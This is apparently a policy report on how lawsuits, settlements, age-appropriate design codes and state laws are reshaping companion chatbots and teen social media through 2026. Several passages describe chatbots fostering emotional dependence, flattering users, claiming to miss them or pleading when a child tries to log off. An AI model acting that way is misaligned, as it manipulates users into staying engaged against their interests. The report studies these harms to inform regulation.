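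On 16 September OpenAI announced that it was building a system to guess from people's use of ChatGPT whether they were under 18. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. Parents of teenagers who had died testified in the Senate the same day. OpenAI began applying the system to consumer accounts in January 2026.

OpenAI maintained that its safety work was already underway when the Raines sued, and it has some evidence for that. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which OpenAI published three weeks before the suit, stated that the goal was not to hold users' attention. The same post said that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, though a dependent user would also return often.

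None of the suits described earlier concerns Meta's chatbots, so the company offers a rough comparison. In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that allowed its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. By late October, Nolan reports, Meta had announced that parents would be able to block AI characters and see summaries of what their teenagers discussed with them. Bad press and the FTC inquiry, which also covered Meta, may have been enough to produce parental controls. But Meta was already fighting hundreds of suits over social media, so lawsuits may still have played a part.

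### Crisis handling and dependence

Because the suits are mostly about deaths, companies might fix how chatbots respond to a crisis without changing the designs that make users dependent. Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law and represents Garcia, called Character.AI's ban a good first step but said it left in place the features that foster emotional dependence, in adults as well as children.

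Crisis handling has improved. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, with help from more than 170 mental health experts, the company cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. In 2026 OpenAI gave the model short safety summaries of worrying context in earlier messages, and safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by a further 39%. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option for adults to name a friend or relative whom the company may notify if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious concern.

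But OpenAI reported more improvement on emotional dependence than on suicide. In its October 2025 tests, the share of replies that met its standards rose from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence and from 77% to 91% for suicide, according to The Decoder. Character.AI's ban also went beyond crisis handling by removing open-ended conversation, which is where a relationship forms, and the company said it was worried about chat that had no harmful content. So the claim that these suits have had no effect on how chatbots handle dependence is too strong.

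The evidence better supports a narrower claim about what has changed. OpenAI wrote the tests and decided what counted as a good answer, and the 97% figure covers only replies to difficult test conversations. It doesn't show that users became less dependent. A chatbot can tell a user that it is no substitute for friends and still be available at all hours, remember past conversations and sound caring. Plaintiffs blame five features of ChatGPT, and two of them, memory and constant availability, remain. OpenAI had started to reduce a third, flattery, months before the Raines sued. Character.AI withdrew open-ended companionship from teenagers but still offers it to adults.

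On this record, companies have mainly changed what chatbots say about dependence and which age groups may use companions. They have changed less about how companions work for adults. One reason may be that no adult has yet come close to winning damages for dependence alone. Another is commercial. The Decoder describes a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors.

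### When a company withdraws a companion

Another worry is that liability makes companies remove things that users value. Character.AI's ban is the clearest case, because under-18s made up about a tenth of its 20 million users (SiliconANGLE, 2025), or roughly two million people. Many of them can't have been attached to a particular character, though. Jain, who wanted stronger action, also complained that the company had not dealt with the possible psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent. The four-week taper at least partly addressed this.

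It is hard to say how much of the ban was due to the threat of damages. As recently as August 2025, the company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told *Wired* that his six-year-old daughter loved using the app. The FTC inquiry, California's new law and the senators' bill all came between that interview and the ban, the bill only a day before the announcement. A company that expected the law to exclude minors soon would have had reason to act first even if nobody had sued.

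It is even less clear whether lawsuits led OpenAI to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. In its notice, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Liability may well have been another reason, since all eight of the original California complaints concern GPT-4o. But OpenAI had first removed the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, nearly three weeks before the Raines sued. It restored GPT-4o for paying users within days because so many of them protested. After the second removal, it kept supplying GPT-4o to software developers, which it probably would not have done if it had mainly feared the model itself.

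Some users were still campaigning for GPT-4o's return eight months after OpenAI withdrew it. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes users filling Altman's question-and-answer session on Reddit with such requests. One supporter wrote on X that the campaign was not stubbornness, delusion or illness. Another, who posts as BlueBeba, proposed in October 2026 that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and keep its data and methods secret. BlueBeba compared this to keeping a cooked dish without asking for the recipe, and complained that OpenAI considered the model too old to offer but too valuable to release.

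Liability plausibly does stand in the way of users who want OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights. People could then run the model without any of the company's crisis safeguards, and families could argue that OpenAI had knowingly published a model it was already defending in court. OpenAI would have reason to refuse even without the risk of liability, because competitors could study the model.

Users also lose companions without a lawsuit. In November 2026 OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 while rolling out its successor, GPT-6.2, and some users called the news painful (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Regulators, like courts, can also cause such losses. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, the month that Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. It restored the feature for existing customers in March, after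 an outcry.

These cases suggest that damages are one of several causes of withdrawals. Still, under current liability law, a company may have to pay for a death if it keeps a risky companion running, but it owes nothing to users who grieve if it shuts the companion down. This favours withdrawal where withdrawing a feature is cheaper than redesigning it.

### Meta's settlement with the states

Lawsuits have changed social media more directly than chatbots, through a settlement that specifies how the product must work. Meta reached the settlement on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, with the attorneys general of 48 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, compared with 29 states in the federal case. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

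Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the payment at about $18 billion over ten years, but PPC Land (2026) reports that the court exhibits put the maximum at $17.2 billion. By Meta's account, about $12.7 billion of it is unconditional, and the other $5.3 billion is due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits for teenagers and make matching payments. Spread over ten years, the unconditional part is about $1.3 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion.

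The design terms cover users under 18 on Facebook and Instagram, and most of them last ten years:

- Teenagers get two hours a day across both apps, and only a parent can lift the limit.
- The apps are closed to them between midnight and 6 a.m., and most notifications are silent from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m.
- Prompts appear after every 15 minutes of continuous use.
- Like counts are hidden by default, and teenagers can choose a feed that Meta has not personalised.
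- Within a year, Meta must be able to tell under-13s, teenagers and adults apart to a set level of accuracy.

Direct messages are exempt from the time limits so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family.

An independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents will check compliance and report to a committee of up to six attorneys general. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta must write a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the public will see summaries of the findings. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states seem to be required to keep the full reports confidential.

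Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the agreement as a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce as its own order. It therefore works like a design mandate, although it came from a lawsuit. It sets product requirements that apply from fixed dates, and the states can go back to court over a breach without showing that any teenager was harmed. Before the settlement, Meta's incentive to take care depended on the chance that someone would sue and win. For the features the judgment covers, it now depends on the chance that an auditor notices a breach, which should be much higher.

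Unlike a statute, the agreement also binds only one company, and Meta points out that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. Meta has publicly urged YouTube and TikTok to accept the same rules, even though that would cost it another $5.3 billion and tighten its own limits. Either it fears losing teenagers to them more than it minds the money, or it doesn't expect them to agree. Because Meta consented, nobody had to decide whether a legislature could have imposed the same terms without violating the First Amendment.

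### Should lawyers and judges write design rules?

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October repeat many of the claims that they and others made against Meta, so a similar settlement over chatbots is a real possibility. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out what it might contain. Half of the report's eight authors work for Tech Justice Law, which represents people suing OpenAI, so they have a stake in its conclusions. But they reviewed nearly 100 past remedies, from car recalls to e-cigarette cases. Their main conclusion, that money alone rarely changes an entrenched practice, is plausible because a profitable company can absorb the payments.

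For chatbots, they suggest banning replies that use emotional manipulation to keep a conversation going, limiting what a chatbot remembers between sessions, and giving minors a default version without human-like features. They prefer bans and defaults to optional controls because most users never change a setting. They leave out staff training, a common feature of past settlements, because there is little sign that it improves design.

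Meta's settlement meets this standard fairly well on time limits, which are on by default, but less well on the feed. Teenagers have to choose the non-personalised version, and endless scrolling is unaffected, as Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix. Jain made the related criticism that the agreement relies too much on parents.

The most useful proposal for relational harm is a "universal holdout" experiment. A company keeps a random group of users on a version without certain features for a long time, and an outside body surveys them and the other users. Existing trials are too short to show whether a warmer or more persistent chatbot leaves people lonelier after a year, but this experiment could. A court that ordered one would produce evidence that regulators and plaintiffs can't easily get themselves.

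Gordon-Tapiero, who wants courts to treat dependence as a design defect, defends regulation by litigation in general in TechRadar's *‘Regulation by litigation is often overlooked as a regulatory tool’*, arguing that broad doctrines such as product liability let courts respond to new technology faster than detailed rules can. The interviewer doubted that this would work in countries that make less use of courts. Litigation can also be slow compared with chatbot development. The Meta judgment came almost three years after the states first sued, and companies can replace a chatbot model several times in that period.

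The economist Kip Viscusi made the classic case against this kind of regulation after the 1998 tobacco settlement, in which the largest cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion and accept limits on advertising. The payments rose and fell with cigarette sales, so companies passed them on to smokers through higher prices. Viscusi objected that the payments were in effect a tax and the advertising limits were regulations, yet no legislature had voted on either in the usual way. The Meta agreement is open to the same objection. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, makes the milder point that neither side gets all it wanted in a settlement.

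This objection seems stronger for companion chatbots than for social media. The two sides in a settlement negotiate for themselves, without the people who would lose something. An attorney general bargaining over GPT-4o would have had little reason to speak for the users who wanted to keep it, and OpenAI, which planned to retire it, would have had none. A legislature may ignore those users too, but it has to vote, and they can at least write to their representatives.

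A judge who orders design changes after a trial also has difficulty knowing whether they will work. After winning a jury verdict against Meta, New Mexico asked a judge to order changes to the company's algorithms and other features. Meta called the demands unworkable and threatened to leave the state, according to Tech Oversight's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*, a newsletter from a group that campaigns against large technology companies. Judges can appoint experts, but they hear only the evidence the parties present and have no permanent staff to check the results.

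American state legislatures considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026). The usual reply that courts have to act because legislatures won't, echoed in the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls*, therefore doesn't fit chatbots, though it was a fair description of social media for most of the past decade.

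Settlements also depend on the defendant having something to lose. Meta could afford to pay and wanted to end a trial that was going badly. The attorneys general had much less leverage over Character.AI, which was bankrupt, and won only protections for users' data.

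## How do age-appropriate design codes work, and have they held up?

A legislature can set design rules without waiting for a lawsuit. The model lawmakers have copied most is the age-appropriate design code, a set of legal standards for online services that children are likely to use. Britain wrote the first, which has applied since 2020, and five American states have passed their own. The American codes have been in litigation for much of the time since they passed, and judges have had to decide which of their design rules in effect regulate speech.

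### The British code

The Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, to write the code. It took effect in September 2020, and companies had a year to comply. The foreword to the ICO's *Age appropriate design code* describes it as an explanation of how data protection law applies to children, "not a new law." A company therefore breaks the law by misusing a child's personal data, and the ICO and the courts must take the code into account when deciding whether it has. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

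Since 5 February 2026, data protection law itself has also required these services to consider what the statute calls "children's higher protection matters," according to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*. According to Mondaq, these include how best to protect and support children and how their needs change with age.

The code protects everyone under 18. A service has to consider it if children are likely to use the service, even if they aren't the target audience, according to the ICO's *Introduction to the Age appropriate design code*. That brings in general assistants as well as companion apps. The 15 standards fall into three rough groups:

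- **Running the service:** treat children's best interests as a primary consideration, assess risks, match protections to users' ages, avoid uses of data that harm children, and follow the company's own published rules.
- **Default settings:** start with high privacy, keep profiling and location tracking off, collect as little data as possible, and don't share it without a compelling reason.
- **Dealing with the child:** explain things clearly, tell children when a parent is monitoring them, don't nudge them into weaker privacy, provide simple tools for using their rights, and apply all this to connected toys.

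Before launch, a provider must complete a risk assessment that lists what data it will collect and why, identifies how this could harm children of different ages, and records what it will do about each risk. If a high risk remains, the provider must consult the ICO before going ahead.

The ICO's final standard on nudging covers only nudges to hand over unnecessary data or weaken privacy settings. The 2019 draft would also have banned nudges that encourage children to use a service for longer. Some of the dropped material remains in the guidance on harmful uses of data, which tells providers not to use a child's data to keep the child engaged and not to suggest that the child will lose out by stopping.

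### What it would require of a companion chatbot

Suppose a companion chatbot remembers what a 14-year-old tells it about a divorce at home. Every evening it sends a message saying that it has been thinking about the divorce and wants to talk. The code would probably have these consequences:

| Feature | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|
| Stored memories | Keep only what the service needs, explain the storage, and let the child see and delete it |
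| Topics chosen from a profile of the child | Leave this off by default unless there is a compelling reason and protection against harm |
| Evening messages | Assess the risk beforehand and avoid using the child's confidences to bring the child back |
| Questions that invite secrets | Avoid pressing for information the service doesn't need |
| Reports to parents | Make it obvious to the child that a parent can see them |

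The provider could reply that memory is essential to a service that offers friendship. That argument has some force, because the code lets providers collect and keep data they need for a feature the child knowingly uses. It is much weaker for the evening messages, which the child didn't ask for.

The bigger gap concerns what the chatbot says. Even without long-term memory, a chatbot can tell a child that it gets lonely, or plead when the child tries to log off. The ICO could argue that the code covers this because the chatbot is processing the child's messages. The ICO's *FAQs on the 15 standards of the Children's code* holds companies responsible for what they recommend using children's data, though not for other people's content, and a chatbot's replies are the company's own. But the standard on harmful uses applies to uses of data that have been shown to be harmful or that go against official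 advice. The main trials of chatbot attachment described earlier recruited adults, so there is hardly any such evidence for children.

The ICO's one prominent chatbot case followed the same pattern. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary notice accusing Snap of failing to properly assess the risks to children before launching My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat. It closed the case in May 2024, after Snap redid the assessment and showed what it had done about the risks. Snap kept My AI, and the case ended without a ruling on how friendly the chatbot could be.

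### What changed after the code

Companies made many changes to child safety and privacy around the time the British code's transition year ended. In the summer of 2021, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for under-18s, Instagram made new accounts private by default for younger teenagers, and TikTok stopped sending push notifications to 13- to 15-year-olds after 9 p.m. In a 2024 study for a research centre at the London School of Economics, Steve Wood counted 128 such changes by Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024. The number peaked at 42 in 2021.

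That timing is decent evidence that the code mattered, but Wood was a deputy commissioner at the ICO when it wrote the code, and the study relied on company announcements. Other governments were also pressuring the same companies in 2021. Counting changes gives a minor new menu the same weight as a change to a default that affects millions of children.

No published study appears to have measured whether children were better off as a result. This would be hard to study because the code applied to the whole country at once, companies made many of the changes worldwide, and the pandemic was disrupting children's lives at the same time. Researchers could compare children on either side of an age limit, such as TikTok's rule that cut off notifications an hour later for 16-year-olds than for 15-year-olds. Nobody seems to have tried this, so the best evidence on the code is about changes to products.

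The ICO has fined few companies. In 2023 it fined TikTok £12.7 million for letting under-13s use the app without parental consent, mostly before the code took effect. In February 2026 it fined Reddit about £14.5 million over children's data, and the owner of the image site Imgur about £250,000. Otherwise it has mostly relied on letters, audits and negotiated improvements. That may be a sensible use of a small staff, but it means a company running a little-known companion app has had little reason to expect the ICO to investigate.

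### California's code in court

California's legislature unanimously passed a similar code in 2022. Like the British one, it covers services that under-18s are likely to use. The state attorney general could seek up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, sued before the law took effect. A federal judge blocked the whole code in 2023 and, after an appeal, blocked it again in 2025.

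The latest ruling, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), came on 12 March from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It lifted much of the block and sent the case back to the lower court. Both sides claimed victory. NetChoice points out that five of the six provisions it challenged are still blocked, while *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, from EPIC, a privacy group that supports the code, stresses the parts that can now take effect. Those parts may not take effect soon, because the state agreed to pause enforcement the last time the case went back (Holland & Knight, 2026).

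A second California law, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, targets feeds that choose posts using data about the user. NetChoice challenged this law too, and the Ninth Circuit left most of it in place in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025).

In both cases the judges had to decide whether each rule restricts expression and, if so, whether it depends on what the expression communicates. A content-based rule faces strict scrutiny, which few laws pass. The state must show that the rule is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, which allows some burden on speech if the rule isn't much broader than it needs to be. A rule can also fail if companies can't tell what it forbids, whatever its effect on speech.

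| Rule | Which law | Position after the rulings | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report on risks to children, including harmful content | Design code | Blocked | Forces companies to give opinions about content |
| Don't use data in ways "materially detrimental" to a child | Design code | Blocked | Too vague |
| Don't use manipulative interfaces to get children's data or harm them | Design code | Blocked | Too vague |
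| Estimate users' ages, or protect everyone as if they were children | Design code | Block lifted | No proof yet that it limits speech |
| Hide like counts from minors by default | Addiction law | Blocked | Depends on the message |
| Make minors' accounts private by default | Addiction law | Not blocked | Applies whatever the message |
| No personalised feeds for minors without parental consent | Addiction law | Not blocked | Some algorithms may not be expressive |
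| No notifications overnight or in school hours without parental consent | Addiction law | Blocked, and the state didn't appeal | Other apps could still send alerts at the same times |

A court can decline to block a rule without finding it constitutional. NetChoice mostly asked the courts to strike provisions down for everyone, so it had to show that each provision's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. The design code could also apply to ride-hailing, ticketing and payment apps, but NetChoice had focused on companies that publish content. A single company with good evidence about its own product might do better.

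### What this means for the way a chatbot talks

Rules about a companion chatbot's data and settings look fairly safe from legal challenge. Turning memory off by default for minors resembles the private-account rule because it applies whatever the child and the chatbot discuss. A limit on evening messages is less certain to hold up. It restricts when a company may speak rather than what it may say, but the judge who blocked California's notification limits objected partly because they singled out some apps. A limit that covered only chatbots might meet the same objection.

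A rule against telling a child "I missed you" applies entirely because of what the message says, and the ruling on like counts suggests that such a rule would be hard to defend. The law in that case let a platform show a teenager a post, and presumably say that others had reacted to it, but not say how many. The court treated that as content discrimination and held that the state could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. If the number of likes gets this much protection, an expression of affection should get at least as much. A ban on warmth in general would be even harder to defend, since an official would have to read the replies and decide which were too warm.

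One way around this is for states to argue that a chatbot's replies aren't the company's speech. The 2025 opinion suggests that an algorithm that follows human editorial directions is more likely to be expressive, while one that only gives users what their behavior shows they want probably isn't. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge again refused to block the feed rules and told Meta, Google and TikTok that predictive feeds aren't protected speech. A companion that drifts towards whatever keeps each user talking would resemble such a feed, while one whose makers wrote detailed instructions about its character would look more like a publisher. The companies that shape their chatbots' manner most deliberately would then get the most protection, which is awkward for regulators who want companies to do that.

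The comparison with feeds is also imperfect because a feed ranks posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot writes new sentences. Users may have their own right to receive those sentences, as Character.AI argued in the Garcia case.

The rulings on vagueness may matter more in practice because legislators can respond by rewriting the unclear terms. The 2026 court objected that harm to a child's well-being could mean anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings, and that a company with millions of young users might be liable if one of them reacted badly. "Best interests" works in a custody case, where a judge learns about one child, but it gives little guidance about children in general. The 2025 court accepted "addictive feed," which the law defines by how the feed chooses posts.

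A ban on "fostering unhealthy attachment" would risk being struck down as vague, while a ban on unprompted messages to a child who has been away for less than a day would be much clearer. But to write a specific rule, a legislature has to know in advance which features cause harm.

### Vermont, Nebraska and the other states

Later codes drop much of the language that failed in California, and EPIC notes that those of Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid the vague terms. Maryland's code, passed in 2024, is in effect while NetChoice's suit against it continues, according to Perkins Coie's *NetChoice Challenge of Maryland Kids Code Moves Forward*. NetChoice also sued over South Carolina's code within days of its signing in February 2026, but no court had blocked it by June, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy* (2026).

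Nebraska's code took effect in January 2026, and enforcement began in July, according to Reed Smith's *Nebraska joins the Kids Code movement*. The original version covered only companies that made at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data, which would have excluded a companion app funded by subscriptions. An amendment in force since 17 July replaced this test with one for companies that earn most of their revenue from online services, according to Loeb & Loeb. NetChoice has sued Nebraska too, but over a separate law on parental consent for social media accounts.

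Vermont's code comes closest to addressing relational harm. *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025) cites it as a ban on designs and data uses that predictably cause emotional harm or compulsive use. Compulsive use means repeated use that materially disrupts an important part of a minor's life, such as sleeping, learning or communicating. A teenager's chatbot use could fit that definition if it caused them to stop talking to friends.

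However, the act provides that the content a minor views can't establish emotional distress or compulsive use. On social media, this separates the design of the feed from the posts in it, which helps the law survive a First Amendment challenge. A companion chatbot's design can't be separated as cleanly from its content. If its replies count as content, the state would have to base its case on reminders, rewards and stored memories, without the affectionate conversation that made those features effective.

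Vermont's code is due to start on 1 January 2027. Governor Phil Scott vetoed an earlier version over First Amendment concerns, according to Ungovr's *Vermont*. NetChoice sued in November 2026, arguing that the code restricts speech, takes decisions away from parents, and doesn't explain what kind of age check is good enough. *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the attorney general published final rules in October, but according to *CCIA Urges More Time for Businesses to Comply* (Jones, 2026), an industry group was still commenting on revised rules on 19 November. With about six weeks left, companies had some reason to be unsure what to build. EPIC's *NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits Against Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code* argues that the suit repeats arguments courts have already rejected.

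### Finding out who is a child

Britain's and California's codes for children let providers either establish users' ages with a degree of certainty that suits the risk or give everyone the protections meant for children.

Age estimates are sometimes wrong, and when most users are adults, even a good system wrongly flags many of them as minors. Suppose a companion app has a million users, a tenth of them under 18, which is roughly Character.AI's share before its ban. If the system correctly identifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults, it flags 90,000 minors and 90,000 adults, so half the people it flags are adults. It misses the other 10,000 minors. Those adults must then prove their age or accept a restricted companion, which may upset the most attached of them.

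On privacy, NetChoice argues that such checks push companies to collect sensitive data from every user, including adults. The worry is reasonable. Sugue reports that members of Congress from both parties have questioned identity-verification companies after a breach exposed many identity documents. California replies that some methods need no new data, and the Ninth Circuit criticised the lower court for overlooking the state's evidence. A chatbot provider can often guess a user's age from the conversations it already holds.

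But that solution also reduces privacy, because the provider must analyse intimate conversations to classify the user. NetChoice adds that Vermont's limits on using minors' data could stop companies from identifying underage accounts at all. If that reading is right, the limits undermine the law's own protections for minors, and the state could fix this by letting companies use the data solely to identify those accounts.

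Courts have become more tolerant of age checks. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites and said that "adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification." In October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge to Georgia's limits on social media for under-16s (Reason, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law*, 2026) and allowed Florida to enforce its own limits (Law360, *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*). These laws restrict who may use a service, so the rulings offer little guidance on rules about how a service talks to its users.

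Critics fear a wider effect on expression. Molly Buckley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in Techdirt's *Age estimation stories* that age checks introduced for adult sites have spread to more and more categories of lawful speech. Companies worried about fines may also remove material that teenagers need, such as frank advice about sex or depression. Supporters answer that the codes regulate data and features such as autoplay rather than content, as Irwin (2024) told Vermont's legislature. That answer is good for a video site but less convincing for a companion chatbot, because the easiest way for a provider to reduce its risk is to make the chatbot refuse to discuss anything personal.

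### Do the codes fix what lawsuits can't?

The codes avoid the worst problem with liability for relational harm, which is that almost nobody sues. A regulator only has to show that the provider broke a rule, not that a chatbot harmed a particular child. Suppose complying costs $10 a year per child and the fine for a negligent violation is California's maximum of $2,500 per child. Compliance is then cheaper if the yearly chance of a fine exceeds 0.4%.

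Even a chance that small requires a regulator with enough staff to check. The Snap inquiry took the ICO most of a year and covered one chatbot from a large, cooperative company. Fines, like damages, are also limited by what a company can pay, and California has so far been unable to impose any under its code because courts blocked it before it took effect.

An economic advantage of broad standards is that mandatory risk assessments make companies study their own products and share what they find. These assessments are central to Britain's system, but American courts have made them hard to require. They were the first part of California's code to be blocked, at least where they required companies to judge how harmful content was. The judge in the addiction case also blocked a requirement to report each year how many minors use a service, and the state didn't appeal. An American regulator may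 therefore have to set rules for chatbots while knowing less about them than its British counterpart.

Broad standards create uncertainty. A provider that can't tell what "best interests" requires is in much the same position as one guessing what a jury will consider reasonable care. Specific rules avoid this uncertainty but can't adapt to each product. The evidence on individual features of companion chatbots is thin, so a legislature could easily regulate the wrong ones.

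The codes' largest omission is adults, who are protected only if a provider chooses to treat all its users as children. Providers could easily do this for some settings, such as unprompted messages, by switching them off for everyone and letting adults turn them back on, which would also avoid the need for age checks. A stricter version would take features away from adults who want them, which would make the free-speech case against the state much stronger.

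## What do laws on companion chatbots require, and do those features work?

Age-appropriate design codes mostly govern data and settings. Companion chatbot laws also govern the conversation, including when a chatbot must identify itself as software, what it must do when a user mentions suicide and, in the newest statutes, how affectionate it may be. The most widely copied requirement, a regular reminder that the user is talking to a machine, has some of the weakest evidence behind it.

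### What companies must do, and from when

New York's companion chatbot law has applied since 5 November 2025. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), operators must tell every user, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues, that they aren't communicating with a human. The opening notice is required no more than once a day. Operators must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service.

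California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a notice that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was (AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). Operators must do more for users they know are minors, including reminding them every three hours to take a break. The law covers any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so Eichen and Leong, in *Adam's Law* (2026), expect it to cover some general assistants.

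Stricter laws have passed but haven't taken effect. In September 2026, California enacted Adam's Law (SB 1119), named after Adam Raine, with OpenAI's support (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. On 28 October, New York's governor signed a ban on twelve "unsafe" features for minors, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect the same day (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*), and Nebraska's takes effect six months later (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

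The table sets out the main duties. The reminder intervals in other states come from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

| Duty | New York | California | Other states | Abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and reminders | In force: all users, at the start and every three hours | In force: anyone likely to be misled; known minors every three hours | Every three hours for all users in Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island; for minors only in Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon; hourly for minors in Connecticut and Washington | EU: unless obvious. China: after two hours, and on signs of dependence |
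| Crisis protocol | In force | In force | In every state MultiState covers | China: must intervene in extreme distress |
| Limits for minors | From January 2027: no use of personal matters from earlier sessions | From July 2027: one hour per session, two per day, memory and push notifications off unless a parent changes this | Most restrict sexual or romantic content | China: no virtual partners or relatives. Australia: age checks for sexual and self-harm content |
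| Manipulative engagement | From January 2027, minors: no flattery or claims of emotion | From July 2027, minors: no discouraging breaks, no excessive praise | Washington, from January 2027, minors: no romantic bonding or requests for gifts to keep the relationship going | China: no induced dependence. EU: no manipulation likely to cause significant harm |
| Reporting | No regular reports | From July 2027: yearly count of crisis referrals. By 2029: audits of large companies | Oregon: annual filings | China: security assessments and algorithm filing |

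Unless the legislature changes them, California's companion chatbot laws will require less for minors in the first half of 2027 than they do now. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes SB 243's duties towards minors, including the three-hour reminder. It sets no later date for the deletion, which should therefore take effect with the act on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties begin six months later.

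In the EU, the AI Act's disclosure duty has applied since August 2026. Frei and Sparzynski point out that it may not reach well-known chatbots such as ChatGPT, because everybody already knows they are AI. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned manipulative techniques that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Its preamble includes harm that builds up over time, as relational harm can, but losing a few evenings a month to a chatbot probably wouldn't count as significant. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, brought companion chatbots under industry codes in March 2026, but those codes cover children's exposure to harmful content and barely address attachment.

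China's rules come closest to naming relational harm. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and ban excessive pandering and induced dependence that damage a user's real relationships, according to *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), a report in a state-run economic newspaper. Providers may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service and must be able to warn of over-reliance, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (香港中通社, 2026), a Hong Kong news agency report. These duties protect adults too, whereas the American limits on what a chatbot may say mostly protect minors.

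### Reminders that the chatbot isn't human

A reminder that a chatbot is not human can change behaviour when it corrects a user's belief that it is. In a 2019 field experiment, Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned over 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or a human. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by almost 80%. In 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues reported nine experiments with more than 6,000 people, who rated replies as less supportive when they were labelled as coming from AI instead of a person.

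Companion users already know they are talking to software, and they form attachments anyway. In a 2018 experiment by Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner, 98 students talked about their feelings or about neutral facts with a partner they were told was either a chatbot or a person. A person wrote the replies in both cases. Talking about feelings helped students about as much when they believed their partner was a chatbot. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that Sewell Setzer's conversations on Character.AI carried a notice that everything the characters said was made up.

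Reminders that a chatbot is artificial may even backfire. Frei and Sparzynski cite research in which knowing that a system is artificial made people, especially socially anxious ones, trust it more and tell it more. In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues interviewed people through an on-screen character. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid to disclose things about themselves and showed sadness more openly than those who believed a person was. A reminder may therefore encourage someone who is ashamed to tell a friend about their drinking to keep confiding in the chatbot.

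The public-health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that reminding isolated people that their companion can't care about them may deepen their distress. Their argument conflicts with Frei and Sparzynski's suggestion that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where a reminder would hurt most.

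None of these experiments repeated a reminder over weeks of companion use, so the size of either effect is unknown. Researchers could help measure it by comparing teenagers in Connecticut and Washington, who are due to see hourly reminders, with those in Idaho, who see one every three hours. This comparison would not be possible if companies applied the strictest interval everywhere to save trouble.

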